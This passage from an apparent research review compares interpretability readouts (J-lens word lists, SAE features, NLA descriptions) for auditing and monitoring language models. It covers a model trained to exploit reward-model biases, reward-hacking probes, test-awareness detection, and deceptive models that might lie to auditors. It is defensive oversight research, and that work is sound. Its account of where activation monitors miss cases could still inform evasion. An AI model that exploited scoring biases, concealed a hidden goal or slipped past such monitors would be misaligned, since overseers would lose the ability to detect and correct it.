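| 16 random directions | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space component (16 vectors) | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The J-space component did slightly worse than random directions. The comparison slightly favors the random directions because they stay fixed, which suits a linear probe, while the J-lens vectors vary from one activation to the next. But the J-space scores are low regardless, and nonlinear probes did not raise them above those of the random directions. A person reading the printed list would probably do no better, since the list leaves out exact strengths that a probe can use.

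The high scores for the whole activation come from probes tested on the same pairs of people they were trained on. When Dawlah and colleagues trained on two pairs and tested on the third, the whole activation scored 0.283, well below chance, which they attribute to the probing setup. Probes at the token for the person in question transferred somewhat better, scoring 0.594 to 0.644. So the activations contain the roles, but the study doesn't show a single direction for "the one acting" that a monitor could apply to new people.

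For the intervention, the team looked for a direction that makes the model more likely to name a given person as the agent. A push along this direction could work by changing the person's role or just by favouring the word for that person. Suppose the log-odds of answering "doctor" are 3 when the doctor acts and −3 when the nurse does, a gap of 6. A push that favours the word "doctor" might raise both by 1, to 4 and −2, which leaves the gap at 6. A push that makes the doctor the agent should have most of its effect when the doctor isn't already the agent, so it might change the log-odds to 3 and −1, which narrows the gap to 4.

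On Gemma-3-12B, pushing in opposite directions moved the log-odds by +0.94 and −0.99, while a random push moved them by −0.01. But in all three models, the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence changed the gap at least as much. The pushes that worked seem to have changed which word the model favoured rather than who did what.

However, the edits may have been too weak to change the roles. As a check, the team swapped the J-lens components for "doctor" and "nurse", which should have made the other word much more likely. Its probability rose by at most 0.0048, below the minimum of 0.05 that the team had set. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about condition 2.

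The team also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at the person's token. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on questions about roles fell from 0.990 to 0.740, while accuracy on questions about which person fitted a professional description stayed at 0.920. Removing random directions had little effect. Qwen3.6-27B did not show this drop, and Gemma-3-12B got worse at both kinds of question. So in at least one model, the J-space helps keep track of roles even though probes can't read the roles from it. That model was larger than Gemma-3-12B and was the only one trained to follow instructions, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

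Dawlah and colleagues suggest running the same comparison with an NLA on Gemma-3-27B-IT. This is worth doing because success on sentences where the J-lens fails would be much stronger evidence for the NLA than a fluent example.

### Auditors with different readouts

A more practical way to compare readouts is to give them to an auditor. Gurnee and colleagues did this with the eighteen claims about Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned earlier. The auditor was another copy of Opus 4.6 that could read the transcript and request readouts at any token. The conditions differed only in the type of readout, which was J-lens lists, SAE features or NLA descriptions. A judge model scored the auditor's answer on each claim out of ten, with half the points for being right and half for the quality of the evidence, and the team averaged the scores over ten runs.

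| What the model did in the transcript | Claims | J-lens auditor against NLA auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to blackmail an executive, without mentioning a test | 1 | About equal |
| Wrote a couplet ending in "rabbit" | 4 | About equal |
| Reported its own answer, 491, when a rigged calculator returned 492 | 4 | About equal |
| Kept deriving 24 but writing 48 | 3 | About equal |
| Answered a message in English with Russian | 3 | 6.0 against 9.9 |
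| Answered 42 when asked for an odd number | 3 | 4.5 against 10.0 |

The J-lens auditor did slightly better than the NLA auditor on the first four transcripts. It did modestly better than the SAE auditor on four claims and worse on one. This is a good result for such a simple tool, especially since the team limited it to one layer to match the NLA.

The transcript probably supplied much of the missing structure. If a readout shows "rabbit" at the end of a couplet's first line, anyone who has read the couplet can see that the model is planning a rhyme. No auditor worked from the transcript alone, so the scores don't show how much any readout added.

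On the question about odd numbers, the list couldn't show that the model registered its answer as achieving a hidden goal, because it left out the relation between the answer and the goal. Words such as "reward" and "contestant" would also fit a model that had noticed a reward but didn't intend to pursue it.

The J-lens auditor failed on the Russian reply for a different reason. The user had written in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room. The claim was that the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka". The auditor found no specifically Russian tokens at those positions and answered no. "Russian" is an ordinary word, so a missing relation can't fully explain this. The model may have represented "a person whose first language is Russian" in a direction far from the J-lens vector for "Russian", or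 the relevant words may have appeared at a layer the auditor couldn't see.

The auditor may also have been right. The answer key came from NLA findings, so an auditor who correctly rejected a false NLA claim would lose points. Because this circularity favours the NLA, the cases where the J-lens matched the NLA's score are stronger evidence for the J-lens than its low scores are against it.

Some of the key has independent support. When the NLA team changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so "vodka" wasn't the only cue. But another cue could have come later in the message, so the claim about the message's beginning still depends on the NLA. The evidence for the calculator transcript is better, because an attribution graph showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91, from the model's own calculation, outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92, from the tool.

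Researchers can remove the circularity by planting the answer themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases in the models that score AI responses, then trained further to exploit most of them. To succeed, an auditor had to work out that the odd behaviours were connected because the model was knowingly exploiting scoring errors.

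The idea of a scoring bias links behaviours to a reason for them, and the readouts differed as expected. The SAE evidence included features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of a scoring bias. In successful runs, NLA descriptions of a recipe labelled the chocolate as a known scoring bias. The NLA helped auditors explain the odd behaviours they had found, but did not help them find many more.

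Even here, the description might not have come from the activation. The NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so it had learned about the invented biases too. This hardly matters for an audit, since the auditor wants to find the motive by any means, but it weakens the evidence that the readout captures a relation in the activation. An audit could test this directly by including reversed claims, such as "the model trusted the calculator over its own answer" and "the model trusted its own answer over the calculator". An auditor with a useful readout should accept only one of them.

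### When two words are enough

Some questions can be answered by a readout with hardly any structure. Gurnee and colleagues compared their two-word detector of test awareness, based on "fictional" and "simulation", with NLA descriptions at the start of about 94,000 model turns in transcripts of Opus 4.6. The NLA method had flagged 198 of these positions as showing unstated awareness of a test. The two-word score distinguished them from 594 unflagged positions with an AUC of 0.853, which means that a randomly chosen flagged position scores higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 85 percent of the time.

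The detector also passed checks that don't depend on the NLA. Its score rose steadily on all six evaluations when the team steered the model towards representations of being tested. Rewriting prompts to look more like real use lowered the average score on all eleven evaluations the team tried, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.

A word list with "fictional" near the top is good evidence that a scenario seems made up, because this involves describing only one situation and not identifying anyone's role. A word list would be much poorer evidence about whether the model is misleading a grader or suspects the grader of misleading it.

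An AUC of 0.853 is still too low for an alarm that has to find rare cases. If the scores of flagged and unflagged positions follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that only 1 percent of unflagged positions exceed would catch about 20 percent of the flagged ones. Among 94,000 positions, that means about 40 hits and 940 false alarms. Some of the false alarms might be real cases that the NLA missed, but someone would have to check them all. The score is more useful for comparing whole sets of transcripts, where such errors partly average out.

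### What each readout costs

The readouts need very different amounts of computing. We can estimate these amounts for Qwen3.6-27B by counting the weights each method uses per reading and comparing that count with the 27 billion weights the model uses to process one token. Actual running times will depend on the hardware.

| Readout of one activation | Preparation | Computing per reading |
|---|---|---|
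| J-lens, 1,000 chosen words | Averaged Jacobians, no training | 0.02% of the model's own work on a token |
| J-lens, all 248,320 tokens | The same | 5% |
| SAE with a million features | A trained dictionary for the layer, plus labels | 19% |
| NLA | Two trained models of roughly the target's size | About 500 times the model's work on a token |

Most of the computation in a full J-lens reading goes into comparing the result with the whole vocabulary, and the matrix multiplication takes little. A monitor that checks a short list of words therefore needs almost no computation. It should use the raw scores, because probabilities computed over the short list always sum to one. If every word on the list concerned violence, a question about the weather would still make one of them look likely.

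A better lens doesn't have to use more compute to run. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which groups a layer's activations into clusters and fits a Jacobian to each. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. The J++ lens identifies the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. But it still uses one matrix per layer and produces a list of tokens, so it should help with finding the right words but not with how they fit together.

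At the other extreme, Anthropic regards NLAs as too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training.

### Use in monitoring

Demand for such monitors is growing because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards work that can help with safety within 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations directly.

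Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey doesn't consider the tools reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence. The tests of individual claims support this caution, since a description can have the right theme but the wrong details. After an incident, investigators want to know what the model was thinking when it acted, and the answer will often depend on a detail such as whom it meant to deceive.

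Applying an NLA to every token takes about 500 times as much computing as running the model itself, so it makes sense to run a check that needs little computing on every token and apply the NLA only where something looks suspicious. If the check flags one token in a thousand, the NLA adds about half of the model's own computing.

A word list doesn't show who is doing what to whom, but this matters less in the low-compute check than it would in a final verdict. "The model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model" should trigger the same words, so the check would flag both, and the next stage can remove the false alarms. Missing words are a more serious problem. If nothing Russian appears in the list, for example, the check never passes that position to the NLA.

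When the question is known in advance, a trained probe may be a better first check. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect it in real time. A probe doesn't need a word for the concept, and it could learn a relation if its training examples include cases that reverse it. For reward hacking, these would be texts in which the model reads about someone else's cheating or repairs it. Without them, the probe might respond to the topic of cheating.

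The NLA stage must then determine who is doing what, and the role-swap test would measure how often it gets this right. An auditor could also, with almost no effort, ask the model directly whether it thinks it is being tested. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the model can draw new conclusions from the whole transcript when asked, and that a deceptive model might not answer honestly.
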